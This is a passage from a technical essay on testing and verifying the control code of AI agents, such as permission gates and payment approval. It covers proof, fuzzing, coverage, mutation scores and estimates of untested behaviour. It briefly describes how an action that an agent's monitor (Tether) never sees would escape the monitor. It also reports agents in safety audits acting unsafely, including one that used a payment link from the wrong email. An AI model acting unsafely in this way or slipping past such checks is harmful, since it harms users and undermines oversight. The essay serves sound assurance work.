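It also can't detect a mistake that both versions share. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, but Knight and Leveson's 27 program versions often failed together. A model and a production gate written by one team from the same requirements are probably less independent than two commercial compilers. If the team forgot about lost confirmations, both versions would contain F2 and agree.

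### Cedar

Amazon Web Services used this combination to develop Cedar, an open-source language for writing permission rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that translates an AI agent's instructions and tool descriptions into Cedar policies.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains why the team wrote a model in Lean and separate production code in Rust. Deploying the Lean version would have removed the gap between model and production code, but Lean had few libraries and few experienced developers, and debugging might have required reading generated C code. Tools for proving properties of Rust code directly could not yet handle enough of the language.

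The model has 1,673 lines, the proofs 5,714 and the production code 15,693. Among other things, the team proved that Cedar denies a request unless some rule permits it, and that a rule forbidding a request overrides any that permit it. The team also runs each random test for six hours every day, which usually produces millions of inputs. The model is fast enough for this. It takes a median of 6 microseconds to decide a request, compared with 10 for the production code.

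By 2024 the team had found four bugs through proof and 21 through random testing.

| Method | Part of Cedar | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Validator, which checks policies for type errors before use | 4 |
| Differential testing | Authorizer, which allows or denies requests | 6 |
| Differential testing | Validator | 4 |
| Property-based testing | Parser and formatter | 8 |
| Property-based testing | Validator | 3 |

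The two methods mostly examined different things, so these totals do not show that testing is five times as effective as proof. The parser and formatter had no Lean model, so no proof could have found the eight bugs there. The ten bugs from differential testing were disagreements between the model and the production code, which a proof about the model alone can't reveal. At least one of them was an error in the model, which rejected a valid internet address.

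The fairest comparison is on validation soundness, the property that a policy accepted by the validator never causes a type error. Testing this property on the production code found three bugs, all before the team had completed the proof. Attempting the proof also exposed three bugs. The separate proof that Cedar's functions always finish exposed a fourth bug, which let the validator run forever on certain inputs. Random testing had missed it because the generator was extremely unlikely to produce such an input.

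Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that random testing missed. Three, including the endless loop, needed inputs that the generator was very unlikely to produce, as did F1 in the payment gate. Another three involved malformed policies or schemas, which the generators did not systematically produce. The last three, like F3, were in functions that the tests never called.

Even the inputs that reached the right code were often too simple. In a typical run of one generator, 35.5% of the policy conditions were just "true" or "false". The team added a generator for more varied expressions, which reduced the figure to 9.7%.

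Some disagreements between the model and the production code came from unclear requirements rather than coding mistakes. In an early version of Cedar, the two measured string length in different units. The team eventually removed the string-length feature because they decided it would confuse users more than it helped them.

### What 10,000 agreements support

In *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, McCann (2026) applies a similar method to Mashin, a system for running AI workflows. McCann proved 454 theorems and lemmas about a model of the system. The main result is that a program in the model can affect the outside world only after a permission check. To compare the model with the production system, McCann copied part of the proved specification into a 148-line program and tested seven properties on 10,000 random inputs each.

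On the 188th input, the production code refused a command that the specification allowed. One part of the code called the required permission `compute.exec`, while the list of permissions contained only `compute.code.execute`. Unit tests had missed the mismatch because each part worked in isolation. This bug broke no safety rule because it blocked a legitimate action, but a similar mismatch could allow a forbidden one.

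After McCann fixed the bug, the tests found no disagreements. If the inputs were independent, 10,000 agreements on whether to allow a request put a 95% upper bound of 0.03% on the disagreement rate for inputs from that generator. This bound does not apply to real use.

It isn't valid to lower the bound to about 0.004% by adding up all 70,000 inputs, the total the paper emphasizes, because the seven properties test different things. One property directly compares decisions to allow or deny every type of request. Others check, for example, that logging is always allowed or that identical inputs produce identical hashes. Passing those tests provides little evidence about whether the production code would wrongly allow a network request.

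Exhaustive testing may have been a better choice than random sampling for the permission check. The model has 14 kinds of request and eight permissions, which gives 14 × 2⁸ = 3,584 combinations at each trust level. A program could check them all in seconds. If each test covered one combination, 10,000 uniform draws would miss about 6% of them even with only one trust level.

It is also unclear which code the tests ran. Most of the paper describes comparing the model with the production system, but its limitations section describes comparing the model with the copied program, "not the BEAM runtime directly" (BEAM is the software on which Mashin runs). If the limitations section is right, the agreement shows mainly that the copy was accurate. But the bug in the production system's permission list suggests that the tests ran at least some production code.

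McCann's claim that the evidence meets the same standard as that for seL4, a verified operating system kernel, seems too generous. Iammongkol and colleagues note that seL4 has a machine-checked proof that its C code follows its specification, which is much stronger evidence than 10,000 agreements.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between proof and testing more clearly. The system controls agents that run shell commands, whose effects are often hard to predict from their text. Its Isolate component runs each command in a temporary environment and infers what the command did as a list of simple actions, such as copying or uploading a file. A monitor written in Lean then checks the list against a policy to determine whether the effects become permanent.

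The researchers proved that their 24-rule policy maintains seven invariants on traces of any length. One is that data labelled "secret" never enters the agent's context. But these traces contain only the actions that Isolate reports. If Isolate fails to report an upload, the monitor can't block it, even though the theorems remain true.

Sistla and colleagues therefore fuzz Isolate. Their generator starts with a known list of actions and writes a random script that performs them. The test runs the script, gives the monitor both the known list and the one Isolate inferred, and compares the resulting decisions and security labels. This is a good use of random testing because it targets a part of the trusted base that would be very hard to prove correct.

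### Fuzzing for bugs that formal verification had found

Trail of Bits, a security company that audits smart contracts, argued in *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024) that fuzzers find the same bugs as formal verification with much less skill and time. To support this, it tried to use its fuzzer, Echidna, to find two bugs that others had advertised as discoveries of formal verification.

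The first bug was in MakerDAO, which issues a digital currency called DAI. The total amount of DAI should always equal the total debt recorded in the system, but calling two functions in an unusual order could break this rule. The bug had been in the live code for four years when the Certora Prover, a formal verification tool, found it. Echidna found it in less than a minute on an ordinary computer.

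The second bug was in Compound, a lending system. Its code used an 8-bit mask to read a 16-bit list of assets, so it ignored some of a borrower's collateral and could seize the assets of someone whose loan was fully backed. Echidna found it within minutes.

These results show that a fuzzer could find the bugs, but not that it would have found them first, because the testers already knew which contracts were faulty and which invariants to check. Trail of Bits itself estimates that writing good invariants is 80% of the work, so the experiment mainly measured the remaining 20%. It also covered only two bugs, which the company chose because they were famous.

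The MakerDAO example is still quite strong evidence for the weaker claim that checking the right invariant probably mattered more than the choice of tool in this case. The broken rule was the system's fundamental equation, and nobody needed a prover to think of it. Someone could have written it as a property and fuzzed it at any time in those four years.

*Federated Formal Verification* (2026) provides a partial counterexample, in which the bounded model checker CBMC found three bugs in software libraries that memory-error detectors and the libraries' existing fuzzing inputs had not revealed. One was a calculation in a memory allocator that could wrap around to a small number. This comparison isn't fair to fuzzing either, because a new fuzzing campaign checking the same properties might have found the bugs too. A better experiment would give both tools the same invariants and the same amount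 of time, on code whose faults neither team knew.

Even if fuzzers found every bug that provers do, a clean fuzzing run after developers fixed those bugs would not give the same assurance as a completed proof.

Trail of Bits replies that developers often can't complete such a proof for complex code. The solver may run out of time, or the tool may examine only a fixed number of loop repetitions. Developers may also have to rewrite the code, and then the proof applies to the rewritten version. For example, the correctness proof for an Ethereum deposit contract covers a pseudocode version of its algorithm. Differential testing can provide evidence that the rewritten and original code behave alike, and language models have greatly reduced the work of writing proofs since 2024. The payment gate is small enough that none of these difficulties should prevent a proof.

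The company recommends fuzzing many invariants first and then considering formal verification for the ones that remain. That order makes sense for the gate too. A random test of the approval rule would expose F2 in seconds and give a short example of the double payment, whereas someone attempting a proof would have to work out why the proof failed. But the same test would probably miss F1, so the developer should still attempt the proof after the tests pass.

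## Code coverage and mutation scores as evidence

When a random test of the payment gate passes, a developer can still check what it missed. A coverage tool records which parts of the program the tests ran. Mutation testing puts small faults into copies of the program and counts how many of these faults make a test fail. Both measure the tests rather than the program, so a high score is only indirect evidence that an invariant holds. A low score is easier to interpret, because a test can't detect a violation in code it never runs.

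### Lines, branches and conditions

Line coverage, also called statement coverage, is the share of a program's executable lines that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests produce, so an `if` is fully covered only after its condition has been both true and false.

The gate's random test almost certainly runs every line of `pay`, because no line is specific to the exempt account. The exemption is the second half of the condition `amount >= 1000 and account != 3141592653`, so whether branch coverage reveals F1 depends on how the tool counts branches. A tool that treats the whole condition as one decision reports full coverage after a large payment and a small one, because the small payment makes the condition false. A tool that counts the two halves separately reports that no payment has made `account != 3141592653` false. Random payments would almost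 never hit that account, but the uncovered branch is visible after a ten-second run, and a developer who sees it will probably ask why the exemption exists.

Condition coverage explicitly counts each condition in a decision separately. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, use a strict form that requires 2ⁿ tests for a decision with n conditions, one for each combination. The gate's approval check has two conditions, so it needs four test payments. For the most critical aircraft software, US aviation rules require a less demanding form, MC/DC, in which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three payments are enough to show this for the approval check: a large one and a small one to an ordinary account, and a large one to the exempt account.

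Even a test that makes this last payment will pass if somebody has approved it. The uncovered branch also disappears if the developer stores the exception as data. Suppose the check is `amount >= threshold[account]`, and the threshold is $1,000 for every account except one, where it is $1,000,000. Payments to ordinary accounts then cover both outcomes, and the coverage report doesn't show F1.

### States and transitions

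Tests can cover every branch and still miss F2, which is why branch feedback did not help a fuzzer find it. State coverage is the share of a system's listed states that the tests reach, and transition coverage is the share of listed events that the tests try from each state. Under the rule that no two transfers share an approval, a single $1,000 approval can be in one of four states.

| State of the approval | Correct decision on the next $1,000 payment | Gate's decision |
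|---|---|---|
| Not granted | Deny | Deny |
| Granted, no payment yet | Allow | Allow |
| Paid, and the bank's confirmation arrived | Deny | Deny |
| Paid, but the confirmation got lost | Deny | Allow (F2) |

Tests can cover every branch of `pay` without trying a payment in either of the last two states. Reaching the last state isn't enough to expose F2, because one approved transfer breaks no rule. The violation occurs when a retry follows a timeout.

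The list of states has to come from the requirements, because the gate's records contain an unused approval in both the second and the fourth state. A tool that derived its states from those records would merge the two and count the retry as covered after any normal first payment. A tester who isn't sure the list is complete could instead cover every pair of consecutive events for the same account and amount. Those pairs would include "timeout, then payment" even if no one suspected a fault there.

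### Coverage of the generator's output

Testers can also measure the inputs directly. Hypothesis lets a test attach labels to its inputs and reports how often each label occurred. Useful labels for the gate would include a large payment without approval, a payment of exactly $1,000, a retry after a timeout and a payment attempt after a stop signal. Cedar's developers made a similar measurement and found that a third of their generated policy conditions were just "true" or "false". A tester can set a minimum, so that the run fails if, say, fewer than 1% of sequences contain a retry after a timeout. This catches a later change to the generator that accidentally removes those sequences.

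F3 shows up if the tester counts calls to each tool and compares the counts with a list of every tool the agent can use. `schedule_payment` would have a count of zero. Coverage of `pay` alone can't reveal this. Line coverage of the whole codebase could, but in most agents `schedule_payment` would be one of many functions that no test runs, and tools from outside servers would not appear. Calling the tool once is not enough, because the test also has to move the clock past the transfer date.

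### One mutant worked by hand

A mutant is a copy of the program with one small change, such as a different constant, a reversed condition or a deleted call. Tests kill a mutant if they all pass on the original program and at least one fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

Suppose a mutation tool deletes the line that marks an approval as used. The mutant then accepts repeated payments under one approval, up to the spending limit.

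| Test | Result on the mutant |
|---|---|
| Approve and pay $1,000, then check that the money arrived | Passes |
| Pay $1,000 without approval, then check that no money moved | Passes |
| Random sequences, checking only the spending and stop rules | Passes |
| Random sequences, checking that every large transfer has a matching earlier approval | Passes |
| Random sequences, counting transfers and approvals, with accounts and amounts drawn independently | Almost certainly passes |
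| The same, but often repeating an approved payment | Fails |

The first test runs the line, so a coverage tool would count it as tested. Only the last test would detect that the line is missing.

But the last test kills the mutant only if it passes on the original gate. If the simulated bank sometimes loses a confirmation, the test fails on the original because of F2, and the developer has found a bug before mutation testing begins. If the simulated bank never times out, the test passes on the original and kills the mutant, but F2 remains. Killing the mutant shows that the test can detect an approval reused after a normal payment, which is a different situation from a retry after a timeout.

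Surviving mutants can be more informative. One mutant of the gate drops the condition `account != 3141592653`, which repairs F1. The two versions behave differently only on an unapproved large payment to that account, and a correct test that makes such a payment would fail on the original. So correct tests can't kill this mutant while F1 is present, and a developer who investigates why it survives will find the exception.

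Other survivors are harmless. A mutant that marks the approval as used even after a refusal is stricter than the original, so no test of a safety invariant can kill it. That takes a test that a legitimate payment still goes through. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. For example, changing `> 10000` to `>= 10001` in the spending check has no effect because all amounts are whole dollars. No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, so mutation scores depend partly on convention. They also depend on whether the total includes mutants in code that no test runs. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports a score of 26% with those mutants and 41% without them, for the same tests.

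### How well developers test real agents

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured these scores for the existing tests of ten popular open-source agents. They focused on control code that depends on the model's output, because that code has to handle whatever the model writes. To identify it, they built a program that marks every call to a language model and follows the result through assignments, function arguments, return values and decisions until it finds no more dependent code. All of `pay` would qualify, because the model supplies the account and the amount. Such code made up 22% of the lines in the ten systems but 32% of the branches.

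| System | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| Roo Code | 68% | 62% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| OpenHands | 55% | 53% | 42% |
| Aider | 54% | 49% | 35% |
| Browser Use | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| SWE-agent | 45% | 44% | 24% |
| PR-Agent | 27% | 26% | 17% |
| GPT Researcher | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| RD-Agent | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| Average | 44.3% | 41.2% | 33.6% |

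About 38% of the mutants were in code that no test ran, and another 26% ran without making any test fail. The tests therefore killed only a little over half of the mutants they reached. Xiong and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's high scores largely to reusable test utilities, such as scripted models and local servers, which make it easy to set up a realistic situation and vary it.

The study also classified 700 branch decisions by hand. The tests covered every outcome for 26% of them, some outcomes for 25%, and none for 50%. Decisions that coordinate the agent's steps had the lowest rate of full coverage, at 14%. The rate was 18% for error recovery, where a fault like F2 would be, and 38% for decisions about tool calls.

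Policy guards, the decisions that enforce permissions, did best at 50%, although the sample contained only 30 of them. Xiong and colleagues suggest that these branches are easy to cover because a test can replace the policy with a stand-in that returns "allow" or "deny". Such a test checks that the control code follows the policy checker's decision, but it doesn't run the checker. A developer could therefore cover both outcomes while F1 and F2 remained in the gate.

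To improve coverage, the researchers built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for code that the existing tests don't reach. It prompts the model to build realistic set-ups and lets it look up the definitions it needs. In two hours per system, the tool raised line coverage of the model-dependent code by an average of 26 percentage points and branch coverage by 25.

Xiong and colleagues also tried HarnessTester on 250 bugs that developers had already fixed, giving it the faulty functions but not the fixes. It found 43, or 15 without its special guidance. The best general-purpose tools found two. In recent releases of the agents, it found 122 bugs, 88 of them new, and developers have confirmed 69 of those. In Browser Use, for instance, the code that removes passwords and keys from saved histories skipped any list inside another list. The test that exposed this put a fake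 key in a nested list, saved the history and checked that the file did not contain the key.

These results are useful, and about $82 of model use is cheap for 122 bugs. But HarnessTester missed 83% of the historical bugs even when told which functions contained them, so directing tests at the right code is not enough.

### An audit of tests for unsafe tool calls

Code coverage can't show whether safety tests for a whole agent include enough dangerous situations, because the same code runs whether the agent emails the right person or the wrong one. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, tried to measure this for three collections of agent safety tests. Their method, SafeAudit, has three steps:

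1. A language model turns each existing test into a rule for the agent, beginning "MUST" or "MUST NOT". The researchers keep a small set of rules that together prevent the failures in the existing tests.
2. Another model lists sequences of tool calls that could go wrong and writes 500 new test cases from them for each environment, such as email or travel.
3. The agent attempts the new cases with the rules in its instructions. The share that a judging model still labels unsafe is the "uncovered rate".

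In one new case, a user asked the agent to reply to an invoice and use the payment link from the same email. The agent replied to the right email but took the link from a different one.

Across twelve environments, the uncovered rate averaged about 45% for agents using GPT-4o-mini, 30% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 19% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5, tested in five environments, had rates between 7% and 13%. Chen, Yan and colleagues conclude that existing tests leave more than 20% of unsafe interaction patterns uncovered.

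The experiment shows that an agent can follow every lesson from a benchmark and still behave unsafely, but the percentage is hard to interpret as a share of all unsafe patterns. The tests being audited were the same for every model, so the large differences must come from the agents, for example from how well they apply a rule to a new situation. The denominator also includes only the cases that the generator wrote, and the generator was instructed to discard patterns that simple rules would block. The judging model is 91.5% accurate, so its mistakes alone could explain a good part of GPT-5's rates.

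The uncovered rate rose with the number of cases and then levelled off. This could mean that the generator had found most of the gaps, or only that it had stopped producing new kinds of cases.

### Does coverage predict fault detection?

Many teams set coverage targets because they believe that tests with higher coverage find more bugs. Inozemtseva and Holmes tested this on five large Java programs. They made 31,000 test suites by drawing developers' tests at random, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000, and compared each suite's coverage with the share of mutants it killed. Across all sizes, the two were strongly correlated (rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.95). But larger suites tend to have higher coverage and also kill more mutants. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was usually low to moderate. For one program, the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero.

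The study concluded that low coverage is a useful warning, but that high coverage does not show that a test suite is effective. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted effectiveness no better than line coverage.

Holmes later co-wrote a reply to this line of work. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) objects that developers write tests to exercise particular behaviour, and the number of tests follows from that. They don't draw tests at random until they reach a certain number. Holding test set size fixed therefore removes much of the effect that coverage has in practice.

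They also found a statistical problem in studies of real bugs, where a suite either detects the bug or doesn't. One bug in their data had 6,068 tests, of which 23 could detect it. A suite made of a random tenth of the tests has about a 0.9²³, or 9%, chance of missing all 23, so about 91% of such suites detect the bug whatever their coverage. Because so few suites miss it, the correlation could not exceed about 0.56 even if the measure were a perfect predictor. This undermines a 2018 study by Papadakis and colleagues, which found that mutation scores barely predict the detection of real faults once suite size is fixed. The problem matters less for Inozemtseva and Holmes's 2014 results, because they measured effectiveness as the percentage of mutants detected.

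Chen, Gopinath and colleagues preferred to build suites one test at a time and compare them at equal size. On 231 real bugs, choosing tests that added coverage or killed new mutants worked better than choosing at random. The best method was to choose tests that added coverage until no more could be gained, then target the surviving mutants. This method suits the payment gate because the random test covers nearly every branch within seconds. After that, surviving mutants can still be used to tell a good test from a poor one, but coverage can't.

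Evidence from bugs that reached users is mixed. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarizes two studies by Kochhar and colleagues. One found a moderate to strong correlation between coverage and effectiveness in two systems, while the other found no significant correlation between coverage and bugs reported after release in 100 Java projects.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen repeated the analysis in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026), using 101,123 tests written by 11 language models. When the models were given correct code, those whose tests had higher branch coverage also detected more real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. The correlation was equally strong for mutation scores. Both correlations were calculated from only 13 data points, one per model setting, and the correlations within a single model's tests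 were weak.

When the models instead saw code that already contained the bug, coverage barely predicted whether their tests would detect it. One model read a faulty text comparison and wrote a test that required the wrong answer. Testing code that may already contain a bug is the more relevant case for an agent's developer, who wants to know whether the current control code is safe.

### Do mutants resemble real faults?

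Mutation testing relies on the coupling effect hypothesis, which holds that tests that detect small, simple faults will also detect larger, more complex ones. *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches* (2023) describes a way to check this with real bugs. Researchers look for a mutant that survives all the tests that miss the bug but is killed by the tests that reveal it. If they find one, a developer who had written a test to kill that mutant would probably have caught the bug as well.

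The best evidence for mutation testing comes from a Google study, *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021), which analysed almost 15 million mutants along with past fixes of serious bugs. It found that mutants were coupled with real faults, so mutation testing could have warned developers when they introduced the bugs. But *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), a study at Facebook, cites evidence that standard mutations fail to represent some types of real fault. The Facebook researchers instead derived their mutations from past bugs.

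Faults that people plant by hand aren't necessarily more realistic. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites research in which hand-planted faults made tests look worse at detecting faults than they were. The three faults planted in the payment gate could have the same effect.

For control code, the most worrying gap is probably missing code. Standard mutants alter or delete code that a developer wrote, but F2 exists because nobody handled a lost confirmation, and F3 because nobody added a check before the second tool. A team could follow Facebook's example and write its own mutants, such as one that treats a timeout as a refusal or one that adds an unguarded tool.

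### What a full score rules out

The table shows what 100% on any one measure implies by itself, assuming that every test of the payment gate checks all three invariants correctly and passes.

| Measure at 100% | What it rules out | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | A line that breaks an invariant every time it runs | F1 and F2 |
| Condition coverage | A condition that breaks an invariant every time it is true, or every time it is false | F1, if the test payment to the exempt account had an approval; F2 |
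| Transition coverage | An event that always breaks an invariant in one of the listed states | F2, if nobody listed the lost confirmation as a state |
| Calls to every listed tool | A tool that no test has tried | F3, if the test ends before the transfer date |
| Mutation score, leaving out equivalent mutants | Tests too weak to detect one of the small changes tried | F2, and other faults that consist of missing code |

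## Estimating the behaviour that testing has not yet seen

A coverage tool compares the tests with a list of lines or branches from the source code. Nobody has a list of everything the payment gate can do, so a tester has to use the tests already run to estimate how much remains unseen. Ecologists face the same problem when they survey insects in a rainforest. They catch a sample, identify the species and count how many turned up only once. If a large share did, the forest probably contains many species that the sample missed.

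*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the ecologists' methods to software, treating each test input as one insect and each behaviour of the program as a species. The tester decides what counts as a behaviour, such as the path a run takes through the code, the lines it executes or the output it produces. The approach relies on the hypothesis that the rare behaviours already found provide almost all the available information about the behaviours not yet found.

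### The Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the basic formula while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. Each message used a three-letter group from a code book, and they wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a group they had not met before. Their estimate was

number of groups seen exactly once / number of messages

The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* checks this with a simulation. After 2,000 messages, 802 groups had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next message would use a new group was 802/2,000, or 40.1%. Of 1,000 further messages, 41.2% used a group that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

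To see why the formula works, assume that the tests are independent and that each shows exactly one behaviour. Behaviour i has probability pᵢ. After n tests it is still unseen with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected chance that the next test shows something new is

the sum over all behaviours of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Behaviour i appears exactly once in n tests with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n tests could be the one that shows it. Adding these up and dividing by n gives the average value of the estimate:

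the sum over all behaviours of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only in the exponent, so on average the estimate equals the chance of seeing a new behaviour after one fewer test. This holds however many behaviours there are and however rare they are.

The same result follows without algebra. Suppose we remove one test at random. If its behaviour appeared only once, the test showed something that the others did not. Because the tests are independent, we can treat the removed test as a new one.

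If a tester labels each of the gate's 10,000 random sequences with the set of branches it took, and 12 labels occur only once, the estimated probability that the next sequence will take a new set of branches is 12/10,000, or 0.12%. The tester can expect to run about 830 more sequences before seeing a new set.

Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was about 8 in 10 million. Judging progress by the time since the last new path would have misled the tester both times. At 12 hours, AFL had found no new path for 18 minutes, although the estimate implied one every minute and a half. At 24 hours, it had found one 31 seconds earlier, although the estimate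 implied an average wait of 15 minutes.

### Residual risk, discovery probability and coverage rate

Three quantities are easy to confuse here. Residual risk is the chance that the next test reveals the first bug. Discovery probability is the chance that the next test shows some behaviour not seen before. Coverage rate is the expected number of new behaviours in the next test. They always come in the same order:

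residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ coverage rate

The first inequality holds if bugs count as behaviours, because a test that reveals a new bug then also reveals a new behaviour. The Fuzzing Book makes this precise by splitting every behaviour into two parts, one for inputs that expose a vulnerability and one for inputs that don't. If testing has found no vulnerability, all the vulnerable parts are unseen, so their total probability can't exceed the discovery probability.

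The second inequality holds because a test that executes 1,000 new lines counts once towards the discovery probability but 1,000 times towards the coverage rate. If every test shows exactly one behaviour, the two quantities are equal.

The discovery probability gives the gate only a weak limit on residual risk. If the property detects every violation, then after 10,000 clean independent tests the 3/n bound puts the risk below 0.03%, a quarter of the 0.12% in the example. The 3/n bound is tighter than the discovery probability whenever more than three behaviours have appeared only once.

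The discovery probability also indicates whether more testing is likely to show anything new, which the 3/n bound can't do because it depends only on the number of tests. And the discovery probability covers behaviour that the property doesn't judge. A developer who reads the 12 unusual sequences may notice a violation that a weak property let through.

### Behaviours that arrive together

Most coverage tools record many behaviours per test, since a single run executes many lines. Good-Turing then estimates the coverage rate, which can be far above the discovery probability. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary program. Most runs pass through only 20 to 30 blocks of code, but a few enter a region where a single run passes through about 1,000. The 100th run is the first to enter that region.

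| Runs so far | Blocks seen in exactly one run | Runs containing such a block | Good-Turing estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 1 | 23.0 | 1.0 |
| 99 | 4 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1,021 | 3 | 10.21 | 0.03 |
| 190 | 1,533 | 3 | 8.07 | 0.02 |

An estimate of 10.21 is useless as a probability. It is also unstable, because one unusual run raised it from 0.04. The correction, which Lee and Böhme take from the statisticians Ma and Chao, counts runs instead of blocks:

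number of tests that contain at least one once-seen behaviour / number of tests

This is the same pile argument as before. A test taken out at random would have shown something new if it contained at least one behaviour that no other test did, and it doesn't matter whether it contained one or a thousand. (Ma and Chao were studying Chinese poetry, where rhyming characters tend to occur together.)

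A simple implementation would remember every block that every run executed. Lee and Böhme instead keep only the blocks that have appeared in a single run, grouped by run. When a later run executes one of these blocks, the program removes it from its group, and it deletes any group that becomes empty. The formula uses the number of groups left. They also leave out blocks that can never change the answer, such as one that only leads to other blocks the tool already records. This removed 43% of the blocks on average and made the fuzzer faster.

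They compared the two estimates on eight real programs, using a fuzzer with its coverage guidance switched off. To measure the true discovery probability after n tests, they ran n more and counted how many reached new code. The corrected estimate was more accurate on every program, and its median error was about a fifth of Good-Turing's. The gain ranged from a factor of about 60 on the database SQLite to almost nothing on libpng, a small image library. After 24 hours of one session on the font library FreeType, 425 blocks of code had been reached exactly once, but by only 59 tests in total. Of the next n tests, 58 reached new code.

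Lee and Böhme also tested the estimates as stopping rules. The table gives average times in minutes.

| Program | Stop when the discovery probability falls to | Right time to stop | Corrected estimate | Good-Turing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 7 | 356 |
| SQLite | 1 in 10,000 | 329 | 348 | Not within 24 hours |
| FreeType | 1 in 10,000 | 93 | 92 | 355 |
| libpng | 1 in 10 million | 292 | 539 | 565 |
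| libpcap | 1 in 100 million | 2 | 567 | 781 |

The corrected estimate differed from the true time by a median of 17%, compared with 127% for Good-Turing. These figures exclude libpcap, on which both estimates did badly.

Both estimates are much higher than the actual risk of finding a bug, because most new code that a test reaches contains no bug. On four programs with known crashes, the corrected estimate was about 40 to 350 times too high, and the Good-Turing estimate about 125 to 3,600 times.

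### Why coverage feedback breaks the estimate

All of this assumes that every test comes from the same distribution. A coverage-guided fuzzer violates this assumption by design, because each input it saves changes which inputs it tries next. The resulting error is called adaptive bias.

In the version of the gate that compares account numbers one byte at a time, for example, changing one byte of an input with none of the four bytes right can't produce F1's exempt account, so the next test has no chance of exposing the fault. Once the fuzzer has saved an input with three correct bytes, each mutation of that input has a 1 in 1,024 chance of completing the number. Statistics collected before that input was saved come from tests that could not have exposed the fault.

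In 2018 Böhme reported that the estimators performed well on AFL despite this bias. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for a fixed distribution substantially underestimate the risk in coverage-guided campaigns. An engineer who trusted them might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

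Böhme and colleagues proposed two kinds of replacement, which Lee and Böhme later compared on their eight programs. The first uses only the tests run since the fuzzer last saved an input, on the grounds that the distribution has not changed since then. Its estimates were typically about 2,600 times too low. The second makes a separate estimate for each saved input and averages them, weighted by how often the fuzzer chooses each input. Its estimates were typically about 70 times too high, or 33 times with the correction for behaviours that arrive together. Even the corrected estimates ranged from about twice the true value on SQLite to nearly 700 times on JsonCpp, partly because newly saved inputs start with a very high default estimate.

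An estimate that is too high wastes computing time, but one that is too low leads people to stop testing early and feel safe, so the second kind of replacement is better for a safety check. An even better option for a tester who needs a reliable estimate is to switch the feedback off for a final batch of tests and use only those results. That estimate applies to the unguided generator.

Forecasts of a campaign's future progress are subject to the same bias. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, shuffle the records from a recent stretch of a campaign. This preserves how often each behaviour occurs but removes the trend over time, so the shuffled records resemble a campaign with a fixed distribution. They estimate the coverage rate from many such stretches and extend the trend as a straight line on a logarithmic plot. On four of five programs, the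 error was at most a tenth of that of the standard method from ecology. The forecast fails if the fuzzer suddenly reaches a new part of the program, since the earlier records would contain no sign of this. In Böhme's libjpeg-turbo campaign, for instance, line coverage rose from 70.5% to 83.3% between the 10th and 15th minutes, although an extrapolation had predicted 71.7%.

### Estimating how much code is reachable

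Few test campaigns can reach 100% coverage, because most large programs contain code that no input can run. A tester may therefore want to know what the maximum is. Ecologists estimate the total number of species with a formula by the statistician Anne Chao:

total ≈ species seen so far + f₁² / (2f₂)

where f₁ is the number of species seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. After 24 hours of the libjpeg-turbo campaign, 95 paths had appeared once and 42 twice, so the formula put the number of undiscovered paths at about 107. AFL seemed to have found 97.9% of roughly 5,200 paths. By the end of the week it had found 5,392.

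The Fuzzing Book's own example also produced an underestimate. Halfway through a test of an HTML parser, the formula predicted 65.5 behaviours in total, but the count reached 67 by the end. Chao's formula is accurate when the rare behaviours are all about equally rare, and too low when some are much rarer than others. These misses are small, but we should expect underestimates when testing software, because some bugs are enormously rarer than others.

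In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues cite earlier evidence that existing estimators systematically underestimate maximum coverage. They suspect that adaptive bias is the cause. This is hard to check because nobody knows the true maximum for a large program, and in an earlier study, coverage of almost all real programs had not clearly levelled off after seven days of fuzzing.

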